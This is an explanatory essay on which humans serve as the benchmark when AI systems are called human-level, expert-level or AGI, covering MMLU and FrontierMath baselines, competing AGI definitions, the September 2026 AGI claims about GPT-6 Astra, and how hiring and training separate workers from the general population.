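# Choosing the human benchmark for machine capability: average worker, career expert or exceptional performer

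## What a human benchmark is and what has to be chosen

A human benchmark is the human performance against which people judge a machine. Researchers, companies and lawmakers rely on one whenever they call an AI system "human-level", "expert-level" or "superhuman", often without saying which humans they mean. People differ so much in ability that the same score can place a machine above most adults and below nearly everyone who does the work for a living.

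MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam for language models, has two very different human benchmarks. The exam has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25%. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) reported that workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, scored 34.5%. They estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%. GPT-3, the largest model they tested, scored 43.9%, above the crowd workers but below expert level in all 57 subjects.

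Those figures are now out of date. Leading models score above 90% on MMLU, as Phan and colleagues (2026) note in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, which leaves little room to measure further improvement. Testers have turned to MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options per question. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, reports that the best 15 models all scored above 87% on that version in early 2026.

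The two human figures for MMLU, 34.5% and 89.8%, were produced in different ways. The 34.5% is a human baseline, meaning the measured score of recruited people on the same tasks as the machine. The 89.8% is an estimate, and nobody sat the whole exam to produce it. Hendrycks and colleagues looked up the score that puts a real candidate ahead of 95% of the others (about 87% for the US medical licensing exams) and made an "educated guess" for exams with no such figure. The first figure is therefore an average for people with no special training, while the second is a near-top score among candidates who had prepared for their exams. Probably no one person could reach 89.8% across medicine, law and physics together.

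Anyone who sets a human benchmark has to choose a reference group (the people whose performance supplies the benchmark), a statistic that turns their results into one number, the conditions (time, tools, pay and preparation) and the tasks. Changing any of these four choices can reverse the conclusion about whether the same machine meets the benchmark.

### The reference group

Most disputes about human-level AI involve four groups, illustrated here with translation from Portuguese into English. The general population is all people, or all adults, whether or not they have ever done the task. Most of them cannot read Portuguese. Employed workers are the people now paid to do the job, including a translator who started last month. Career experts have years of practice and recognised competence in one field. Exceptional performers are the best 1% or the single best person. In translation, they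 are the few whom publishers want for a difficult novel.

Proposals for measuring AI use benchmarks from across this range. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for testing how general a system's abilities are, calls for a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a US high-school diploma. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a "well-educated adult". Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) complain in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that in practice testers often use whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers.

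### Percentile, median and standard deviation

Suppose a translation test has a top mark of 100 and a machine scores 60. Ten people from each of three groups sit the same test, with these invented results:

| Group | Ten scores | Mean | Median | SD | Percentile of a score of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 30, 65 | 10 | 0 | 20.4 | 90th |
| Employed workers | 40, 45, 50, 52, 55, 58, 64, 68, 72, 76 | 58 | 56.5 | 11.2 | 60th |
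| Career experts | 58, 66, 70, 74, 76, 80, 82, 84, 88, 92 | 77 | 78 | 9.8 | 10th |

A percentile is the share of a reference group that a given performance beats. The machine, with a score of 60, beats nine of the ten adults, six of the ten employed translators and one of the ten career experts.

The median is the middle score, with half the group above it and half below. For the employed translators, it is close to the mean, the ordinary average. In the general population, three people who know some Portuguese raise the mean to 10, while the median stays at zero. A machine that scored 8 could be described as "below the human average" even though it would outscore eight people in ten.

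The standard deviation (SD) measures how far individual scores spread around the mean. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The machine is about 0.2 SD above the mean of the employed workers and 1.7 SD below that of the career experts. Measuring gaps in SDs makes them comparable across tests with different marking schemes. Where scores follow a bell curve, SDs also convert to percentiles, so a score one SD above the mean is at about the 84th percentile and a score two SDs above is at about the 98th. That conversion fails for the general population here, because one SD below its mean would be minus 10, an impossible score.

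### The statistic

In a 2025 competition at MIT, whether an AI model beat the human teams depended on how the human score was calculated. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes the competition, which used questions from FrontierMath, a set of 300 problems ranging from undergraduate level to ones that challenge Fields medallists. About forty strong undergraduates and subject experts formed eight teams, each with four and a half hours for the same 23 questions. OpenAI's model o4-mini solved 22%, which beat the average team's 19% but not the 35% that the teams solved collectively, counting every question solved by at least one team.

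The model got five questions right, the average team got a little over four, and the eight teams combined got eight. The model's lead over the average team is less than one question, and Epoch AI sensibly calls the two roughly on par. It also thinks the average is too low, because no team had an expert in all four of the advanced topics, and that the pooled score is too generous, because it gives the humans up to eight attempts at a question and the model one. A pooled score also depends on how many teams the organisers invite, since an extra team can raise it but never lower it.

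"The best human" has the same weakness. This kind of benchmark gets harder as testers recruit more people, even if the group they recruit from stays the same. If scores in the group follow a bell curve, the better of two people drawn at random scores on average about 0.6 SD above the group's mean, the best of ten about 1.5 SD above it, and the best of a hundred about 2.5 SD above it. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret research experiments, uses the best human attempt at each task as its expert baseline, with at least two experts trying each task. Burnell and colleagues use the 99th percentile as their top mark partly because it is hard to estimate how uncertain a maximum is.

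A median depends on who is included in the ranking. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of interactive puzzles, measures how few actions a player needs. Ten members of the public try each puzzle environment. For each level, the designers rank only the people who completed it and take the upper-median finisher. If five of the ten complete a level, that is the third-place finisher, who did better than 70% of the people who tried.

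The choice of benchmark matters most while a machine's score lies inside the human range. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement in September 2026 reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. With a score that high, the verdict would be the same whichever figure from the MIT competition was used.

### The conditions

Time limits can lower human scores. Stanford HAI reports that on LongBench v2, a test of understanding very long texts, human experts scored 53.7% and the best model 57.7%, but the experts had 15 minutes, so their score reflects how well they work under time pressure. In the MIT contest, each team had under 12 minutes per question. Members could divide the work, and those who answered a later survey had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem. o4-mini took between 5 and 20 minutes on each problem. Epoch AI thinks the humans might have done substantially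 better with more time.

The MIT organisers let people search the internet and write code but banned generative AI. They paid each participant outside the top three teams $150 and offered a first prize of $1,000, since bored or unpaid people make a weak benchmark. *TasteVal* goes further on preparation, giving its 24 experts, who all had research experience related to their tasks, 4 to 16 paid hours to read up on the field before they started. Experts attempting the same task then got the same time, computing power and AI model to write the code.

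Burnell and colleagues want humans and machines to have the same instructions, answer format and tools. That seems right for measuring an ability. If a system can search the web during a test of historical memory, the test measures its searching. But an employer deciding whether to replace a translator wants to know how each performs under working conditions, where the translator has dictionaries, colleagues and a week, and the machine has whatever its maker built in.

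The employer will also care about price. AI Impacts (2014), a project that studies questions about the future of AI, distinguishes a machine that matches a human regardless of cost from one that does so for what a human would cost. A system that costs ten billion dollars a year to run could matter a great deal for safety, but it would not put waiters out of work.

Readers can weigh such things only if testers report them. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, found that machine learning had no agreed framework for measuring human performance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, now requires testers to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. Testers must also justify their choice of statistic, unless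 they use the mean or the same measure as for the model.

### The tasks

A human score depends on which questions people answered. Research-level problems made up 70% of the MIT competition but only 40% of the full FrontierMath set. When Epoch AI reweighted the results to match the full set, the average team rose from 19% to about 30% and the pooled teams from 35% to 52%. Epoch AI has doubts about this method because it would give o4-mini about 37% on the full set, where the model actually scored 19%. The organisers also chose advanced questions to suit the specialists who took part. They favoured the humans deliberately, because no mathematician knows every field on the test and they wanted to compare reasoning more than breadth of knowledge.

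Some studies assume a human baseline without testing anyone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) compares AI systems with a human baseline of 100% on simulated office work and household chores, on the grounds that people routinely do such tasks. That figure reflects what the designers intended, and real people may score lower. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people a sample of questions from nine published tests of social and common-sense judgment. On average, the participants agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. On one test, which involved telling supportive remarks from unsupportive ones, they agreed 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from random guessing. Many of these questions are matters of opinion, so the answer key may be at fault, but an assumed baseline of 100% would still have been about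 30 points too high.

### Skills that most people have never learned

Many language tests before MMLU covered abilities that, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, almost every child has. An average human score makes sense for those tests. MMLU covers subjects "that people must study to learn", so the average mostly reflects how many people have studied them. In the invented translation data, three adults in ten know some Portuguese and they average 33, which gives the whole group its mean of 10. If all ten adults came from Lisbon, the mean would be much higher without anyone's translation skill having improved. The crowd workers' 34.5% has a similar flaw, because a person who knew the answer to one MMLU question in eight and guessed the rest would score about the same.

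One remedy is to leave out people without the skill. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that compares systems with "skilled adults". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a system on this scale as "Competent" from the 50th percentile of that group, "Expert" from the 90th and "Exceptional" from the 99th. Anyone using the scale still has to decide who counts as skilled. The invented machine that scored 60 is Competent when compared with employed translators, but well short of Competent when compared with career experts.

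Testers can instead keep the broad population and measure abilities that everyone has to some degree. Burnell and colleagues mostly do this, using ten faculties such as attention, memory and reasoning. But they include legal, medical and financial knowledge under memory, and many people have little knowledge of these fields.

Romero and colleagues grade each question by the share of the world's population that could answer it, rather than using a single average person as the benchmark. The level of a question is L = −log_B(p), where p is that share and B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that only one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. A question that requires a skill few people have learned therefore gets a high level.

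The available test data cover only narrow groups, so Romero and colleagues had language models estimate p from the results of smaller groups and descriptions of their members. They checked the method on data where they knew the true answer. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the estimates were off by only 3 to 4 percentage points, against about 7 for the smaller group's raw results. On an international school test of mathematics and science, the estimates were off by 12 to 16 points and correlated less closely with the true figures (roughly 0.5 to 0.7) than the raw results did (about 0.83). The errors grew with cultural distance, which is a serious problem for a scale meant to cover the whole world.

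## Definitions of human-level AI and the humans they name

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad ability at roughly human level or better. "Human-level AI" is an older name for much the same idea. Researchers and companies have defined both terms in many ways. They disagree about which humans a machine has to match, and often don't specify. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, gives the example of "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", which leaves open which humans, which tasks, and how much access and effort each side gets.

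### Definitions based on jobs

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell it from a person in conversation. To pass Nilsson's test, programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* recounts that researchers would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could perform acceptably. According to *What is AGI?* (2013), an article from the AI safety research institute MIRI, Nilsson then relaxed the test to require only that machines be able to do the jobs, whether or not any employer had automated them. One of his reasons was that many present-day jobs will probably disappear anyway, as the making of buggy whips did.

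Nilsson compares machines with employed workers, and the word "acceptably" puts the standard near the bottom of that group. Employers keep many people whose work is below average, so a machine could pass by translating as well as the weakest employed translator. MIRI suggests giving machines a vocational exam for each important job, such as the written and driving exams for a US commercial driver's licence. Those exams would set a similarly low standard, since beginners regularly pass them.

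The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI researchers about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a "typical human". Müller and Bostrom presumably meant the typical person in each profession, since a machine that only matched a typical adult could not fill a tooth or land an airliner. That makes their benchmark roughly the median employed worker.

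Later surveys of AI researchers replaced "typical human" with "human workers". AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) gives the wording from the 2016 and 2022 surveys, in which the milestone arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption. This wording leaves open which workers the machines must beat, so one respondent may have pictured a machine that outperforms the average surgeon and another a machine that outperforms the best. The answers do seem sensitive to wording. Aguilera Briones cites a median forecast of 2047 for this milestone and 2116 for the full automation of labour, even though a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply than workers could presumably do all their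 jobs too.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically ...". It doesn't specify which humans, or whether the bar is their average performance or some other measure. "Humans" most naturally means the people who now do the work, but a system could outperform the average accountant and still lose to a good one. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI differently, as AI that generates $100 billion for OpenAI, according to leaked documents described in *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. That definition has no human benchmark.

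### Percentiles of skilled adults

Google DeepMind's scale of "skilled adults" is the most detailed attempt to fix both the group and the statistic. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, grade a system by how well it performs and, separately, by how wide a range of tasks it can do. Their scale for performance has five levels above "No AI":

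| Level | Standard | Example of a narrow system at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Spelling and grammar checkers |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) |
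| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold (predicting protein shapes) |

To qualify for a level, a general system must reach it on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, which made them "Emerging AGI" overall. They regard "Competent AGI" as the best match for most earlier definitions. One of these came from Shane Legg, a co-author who helped to popularise the term AGI. He described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris and colleagues note that his wording leaves open the question "which people?"

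"Skilled" here covers any adult who has the relevant skill, so the group for English writing is every adult who is literate and fluent in English. Few of them write for a living, so a system could beat 90% of the group and earn the label "Expert" while most working journalists still wrote better than it did.

Even Morris and colleagues find it hard to keep the comparison group fixed. They rate DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert because it produces better images than most people can draw. But "most people" refers to the general population, and a system outperforms most of them if it ranks just above the 50th percentile. Among adults who can draw, DALL-E 2 might have ranked well below the 90th percentile.

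They also don't specify what share of tasks counts as "most", though they expect it to be very high but short of 100%, since individual people's abilities are uneven too and they still count as generally intelligent. Showing that a system falls short is easier, because a critic only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot.

Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's charter definition at the Exceptional level, the top 1% of skilled adults. This is far more demanding than reading the definition as "better than the typical worker", which would fit the Competent level. If performance follows a bell curve, the two readings are about 2.3 standard deviations apart. Their own account of the economic effects suggests a level between the two, because they expect more and more industries to start replacing workers once systems reach the Expert level.

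### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* requires a system to match the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors took their ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from about a century of test results. The abilities include reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed. Each is worth 10 points, and only a total of 100 counts as AGI.

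GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information. The pass mark has to be 100 because of such uneven capability profiles. A system with no long-term memory storage and perfect scores everywhere else would reach 90, but nobody would hire a person with the same gap for a job that takes a week to learn.

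Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to avoid a "superhuman aggregate" of everything that well-educated people collectively know, but they may not have succeeded. Their sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of the Guardian Council in Iran and the use of contrapposto in Greek and Roman sculpture. Many well-educated adults could answer one of these, but few could answer all three without looking something up. A system that needs every point therefore has to outdo nearly every real member of the group. The only way to check this is to give the tests to people, and Burnell and colleagues complain that existing measures of progress toward AGI, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance.

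### Ten faculties and a representative sample

Burnell and colleagues' own framework, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, centres on that comparison. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these.

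Testers would first run the AI system on many tasks for each faculty, using questions that the developer has never seen. They would then give the same tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and work out the percentage of the sample that the system beats on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, with no overall score that could hide a weakness. The educational requirement is a compromise, because Burnell and colleagues want to capture the full range of human ability but also to know how systems will cope with real situations, which often need knowledge that people acquire at school.

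They say a system below the median on even one faculty is likely to struggle in some real situations, while one above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample on any faculty, though even a good sample will miss some of what humans can do.

Few people meet the middle profile, even though it requires only median performance on each of the ten faculties. If people's scores on the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (one half to the tenth power) would be above the median on all ten. But people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means in perfect step, and scores followed a bell curve, the share would be one in 11. About 90% of the human sample would then fail the test because they scored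 below the median on at least one faculty.

Legg, Morris and Allan Dafoe worked on both of the laboratory's schemes, but a percentile in one can't be converted into a percentile in the other. "Skilled adults" are a different group for each task, such as people who know Portuguese for translation from Portuguese, or people who play chess for chess. In the 2026 sample, the same people take every test, so the tests mostly cover faculties that everyone has rather than the skills of particular trades.

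However, a high percentile no longer shows that a system can do anybody's job. A person can have an excellent memory and sharp reasoning without being able to translate a contract. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing systems separately on real workflows before deploying them. Their framework is suited to judging whether a machine has a person's general abilities, while the "skilled adults" scale comes closer to showing whether it can do the work an employer needs.

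### Nobel laureates and combined experts

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses a much higher standard for what he calls "powerful AI", which has to be smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields. Laureates are exceptional performers, but usually in only one field, so nobody alive meets Amodei's standard.

Aguirre thinks there is no single human level, because people differ so much in any kind of cognitive work, so he uses several tiers instead. "Human-competitive" systems perform tasks at the average human level, and "expert-competitive" ones perform most tasks at expert level. His "full AGI" can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and can learn new skills. He asks readers to imagine the ten most capable people they know of combined into one person who knows 100 languages and doesn't need rest. He writes that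 no human has this kind of intelligence, though a large group of top experts would have it if someone could merge them.

### Which bar to prefer

The case for using ordinary people as the benchmark starts from humans being the one undisputed example of general intelligence. If most of them would fail a test for it, the test probably measures something else, such as expertise. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks made an argument of this kind in *Nature* in 2026. It also helps to separate the range of things a system can do from how well it does them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, interviewed in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. On that view, generality came before skill.

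Most of what people hope or fear from AGI depends on things ordinary people cannot do. A machine with the abilities of a randomly chosen adult would not design a drug or break into a power grid, so an AGI label that covers such a machine is of little use to a government or an investor. Ordinary people also make a poor benchmark for anything they have never studied. One fix is to use the typical adult after suitable training. Most people do not know the rules of chess, but many could play passably after a month of lessons. This change is sensible, but it requires choosing how much training to allow, since a month is enough for chess and far too short for surgery.

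People deciding whether to use a system usually care less about what intelligence is. Nielsen (2023), in *Compare AI to Average Humans, Not the Best Human*, argues that AI "only needs to outperform the human you have available". His test scores the machine and the people who typically do the task on the same measure, and the machine passes if it beats their average. Despite the title, his reference group is people employed to do the task, such as radiologists for reading X-rays, rather than average humans. In a remote village with no doctor, there may be nobody available, and then even a mediocre system could be an improvement.

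Nielsen's claim that only the average matters, not the outliers, is harder to accept. Two systems can have the same average while one makes many small mistakes and the other makes a few disastrous ones, and a hospital would want to know which it was buying. His general point still seems right. It makes no sense to reject a system because the world's best radiologist beats it if the patients were never going to see that radiologist.

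Employed workers and career experts are the natural benchmark for an employer or client, because they would otherwise do the work. But machines don't always have to match the quality of their work to replace them. AI Impacts imagines machines that put every hairdresser out of work by giving slightly worse haircuts very cheaply. By a strict definition, these machines would never be "human-level". Similarly, a few customers might always prefer a human waiter, which would make little difference to the economy but would stop AI from ever meeting a definition that covers every job.

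The argument for using exceptional performers as the benchmark is that a small number of people produce much of the most important science, and a laboratory cannot always replace one of them with a larger number of average researchers. Someone who wants to know when AI will speed up discovery therefore has reason to compare it with the best scientists. But if AGI is defined this way, a machine could displace most office workers and still not qualify because it performs worse than Nobel laureates. AI Impacts warns that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any machine technically meets the definition. Agüera y Arcas thinks many people who now say "AGI" really mean superintelligence, AI well beyond any human.

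### Whether anyone could do half of all jobs

Critics often object that no human would pass the job-based definitions. A test that requires a machine to do half of all jobs describes a composite human, an imaginary person as good at every task as the specialists in it. It seems strange to call this "human-level" intelligence. AI Impacts argues that the first machine to be "human-level" at everything would look very superhuman. Its skills would improve at different rates, so by the time it matched people at its worst skill, it would be far ahead of them at many others.

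The strength of the complaint depends partly on how one counts jobs. An economy of 100 workers might have 20 cashiers, 20 cleaners, 20 packers and 40 specialists who each have a different occupation. A quick learner might pick up the three common jobs in a few weeks. That person could then do the jobs of 60% of the workers but only 3 of the 43 occupations, or 7%. If specialists earn four times as much as the others, the three common jobs account for 27% of wages. The same person might pass a "half of all jobs" test that counts workers, but would fail badly if it counted occupations or wages. OpenAI's phrase "most economically valuable work" suggests something like the count by wages, but the charter does not specify a method.

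MIRI's article concedes that the employment test is a bit "unfair" for this reason, but defends it. Many unusually able people could pass nearly all the vocational exams if they had a lifetime to train for each one, and a machine with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep could presumably complete that training much faster. On this reading, the test measures a general ability to learn, which people also have but lack only the time to show. Nilsson similarly wanted systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than a separate program built for each.

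A simpler reply is that a machine that replaces labour has to replace the specialist in each job. No hospital would replace its radiologist with someone who is average at radiology, plumbing and tax law, so it doesn't matter that no single person could do all three jobs. The composite human comes from the division of labour, and any estimate of how much work AI could take over has to use it.

This reply works for questions about the economy but does not justify the term "human-level". *A Definition of AGI* similarly distinguishes human-level AI from "economy-level AI" and covers only the first. Replacing labour does not require a general system, since a thousand narrow programs could do it together. A composite benchmark is therefore right for forecasting unemployment but poor for deciding whether a particular machine is as intelligent as a person.

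### The AGI claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. At a press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

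Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes an October 2025 agreement under which Microsoft kept special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declared AGI. A panel of experts would have had to verify the declaration, and to do that they would have needed to choose a human benchmark. By the time of Astra's launch, this was no longer necessary.

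A few days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived". Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors. Huang had declared something similar earlier in the year, citing the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition or a test. Shortly before the launch, Brockman had said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that people have their own definitions. He said OpenAI once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but it "hasn't played out like that at all".

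Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, responded to another of OpenAI's definitions, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", by asking "Which humans?" and "Smarter at what?" Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales doubted that Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities and expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do but Astra could not. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

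With the definitions filled in, the same model gets different answers:

| Definition | Humans it names | Had Astra met it in September 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's 2023 essay | None in particular | Yes, and so had the models of 2023 |
| *A Definition of AGI* | A well-educated adult | Unclear: depends heavily on long-term memory |
| Burnell and colleagues, median on all ten faculties | Adults with upper secondary education | Unknown: good tests were missing for several faculties |
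| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | The median skilled adult in each task | Plausible, but nobody had shown it for "most" tasks |
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans" doing valuable work | Not shown |
| Keep the Future Human, full AGI | Top experts in every field | Probably not |

The "yes" follows from Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig's argument that language models became general once they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. The other answers are less certain because published scores rarely measure what the definitions require. OpenAI reported that Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores don't show how Astra ranks against workers, who might complete more or fewer of the tasks, so whether it meets the charter's standard remains open until someone measures them. Brockman also cited Astra's high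 score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs them, said it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

Definitions of human-level AI differ on what counts as long-term memory. Brockman does not think it matters whether a system stores what it learns in its internal parameters or in notes to itself in a file, as long as it adapts to what the user needs. *A Definition of AGI* is stricter, and tests the underlying abilities so that a system cannot make up for a missing one by other means. A model that keeps excellent notes could therefore be a good colleague by Brockman's standard and still lose most of the 10 points the paper assigns to memory.

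The top-expert standard requires a machine to match the top expert in every field. Within days of these statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. According to OpenAI, an unreleased model generated the proposed proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. Solving such a problem is work for an exceptional performer, but the AGI Society rightly notes that a different system found the proof, so it cannot count as Astra's own achievement. Ben Goertzel, who helped to establish AGI as a research field, told Musser that Astra did nothing he could not do himself, though it worked faster, and he found that it lacked a creative spark. Equalling one researcher at his own work would be only a start towards the top-expert standard.

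Aguilera Briones had run a more formal version of this exercise before Astra existed, testing the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed under a definition based on task performance but failed under three others: the Levels of AGI scale, *A Definition of AGI* and a definition based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. The economic definition could not be applied without data on whether AI was replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so other judges might have scored the claim differently under some of them. However it is scored, the claim is flawed because its well-educated adult comes from a definition that requires all ten abilities, while the claim requires the machine to outperform that adult on only "many" tasks.

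## How people in a job differ from the general population

In the invented translation test, employed translators averaged 58 points and adults in general averaged 10. A gap like this arises because people in a job had more aptitude for it than most to begin with, have trained for it, and know their particular workplace.

These contributions are hard to separate. Suppose an insurer could put a random group of adults through the same first year as the people it hires, and count how many claims each person settles in a day:

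| | First day | After training | After a year at the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random adults | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| People the insurer hires | 4 | 9 | 12 |

At a hypothetical insurer, an experienced clerk settles 12 claims a day and a random adult settles 2 on the first day, a gap of 10. New hires settle 4 on their first day, so by that measure selection accounts for 2 claims, or 20% of the gap. Training adds another 5 claims, and learning how the firm works adds 3. But if a group of random adults received the same training, the hires would be ahead of them by 4 claims after a year, because people with more aptitude learn more from the same training. Measured at that point, selection accounts for 40% of the gap.

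A language model starts with something like an insurance clerk's training, since it has learned from textbooks and manuals, but it has no information about the clerk's particular employer until somebody provides the files. Exams don't test this workplace knowledge, so they favor the model by removing an advantage that experienced clerks have over it.

### The filters between the population and the job

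People sort themselves into occupations long before an employer sees them. Someone who hated languages at school is unlikely to apply for work as a translator. Education then both trains and filters people, so a degree shows that its holder learned something and was able and willing to finish.

*Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (Autor, 2024) compares air traffic controllers with school crossing guards, two broadly similar jobs in which workers make quick life-or-death decisions to prevent collisions. In the US in 2022, median pay was $132,250 for controllers and $33,380 for crossing guards. Controllers need years of education and apprenticeship, while most states require no formal training for crossing guards. Most controllers could fill in as crossing guards, but not the other way round. An employed controller is therefore a highly selected person, whereas an employed crossing guard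 could be almost anybody.

Licences add a formal barrier to entering some jobs. A licensing exam excludes people who score below the pass mark but does not rank those who pass. Dorsey and Oppler, of the Human Resources Research Organization in the United States, cite a count of about 20,000 US occupational licences and certifications in 2020. Many certifications are voluntary, so this count overstates how many keep people out of a job.

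People with any job are already a mildly selected group. Adults with higher numeracy are more likely to be employed, according to the head of the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries), quoted in DevelopmentAid's *Adult skills in literacy and numeracy declining or stagnating*. Part of that link may exist because people who use numbers at work keep in practice.

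After hiring, dismissals can raise the average performance of people in a job, while resignations and promotions can lower it. If performance follows a bell curve and an employer dismisses the weakest 10%, the average of those who remain rises by about 0.2 SD. If the strongest 10% instead leave for better jobs or move up into management, the average falls by the same amount. A job that people treat as the first step in a career may lose its best workers every year.

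These filters select for more than aptitude. Dorsey and Oppler distinguish what workers "can do", which depends on knowledge and ability, from what they "will do", which depends on factors such as motivation and tolerance of stress. Some adults could do a job well but would not stay in it for long. A skills test doesn't measure what people will do, so it can understate the differences an employer would find between job-holders and everybody else.

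### How far hiring raises the average

We can roughly estimate the effect of hiring with simple arithmetic. Suppose aptitude for a job follows a bell curve in the population. An employer ranks everyone on some signal, such as an interview score, and hires the top 10%. We measure both the signal and aptitude in standard deviations from the population mean.

The average signal among the people hired is φ(z)/p, where p is the share hired, z is the cut-off score and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off. For the top 10%, z is 1.282 and φ(z) is 0.1755, so the average signal is 0.1755/0.1, or 1.755. If signal and aptitude correlate at r, a person's expected aptitude is r times their signal, so the average hire's aptitude is 1.755r SD above the population mean.

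| Share hired | Average signal of hires (SD) | Average hire's aptitude if r = 0.3 | Average hire's aptitude if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 59th percentile | 66th percentile |
| Top 10% | 1.755 | 70th percentile | 81st percentile |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 79th percentile | 91st percentile |

Even if an employer could pick one person in a hundred, the average hire would fall well short of the top 1% in aptitude. If the employer hired the top 10% on a measure that correlates with aptitude at r = 0.3, about three hires in ten would still have less aptitude than the average person in the population. With r = 0.5, it would be about one in six.

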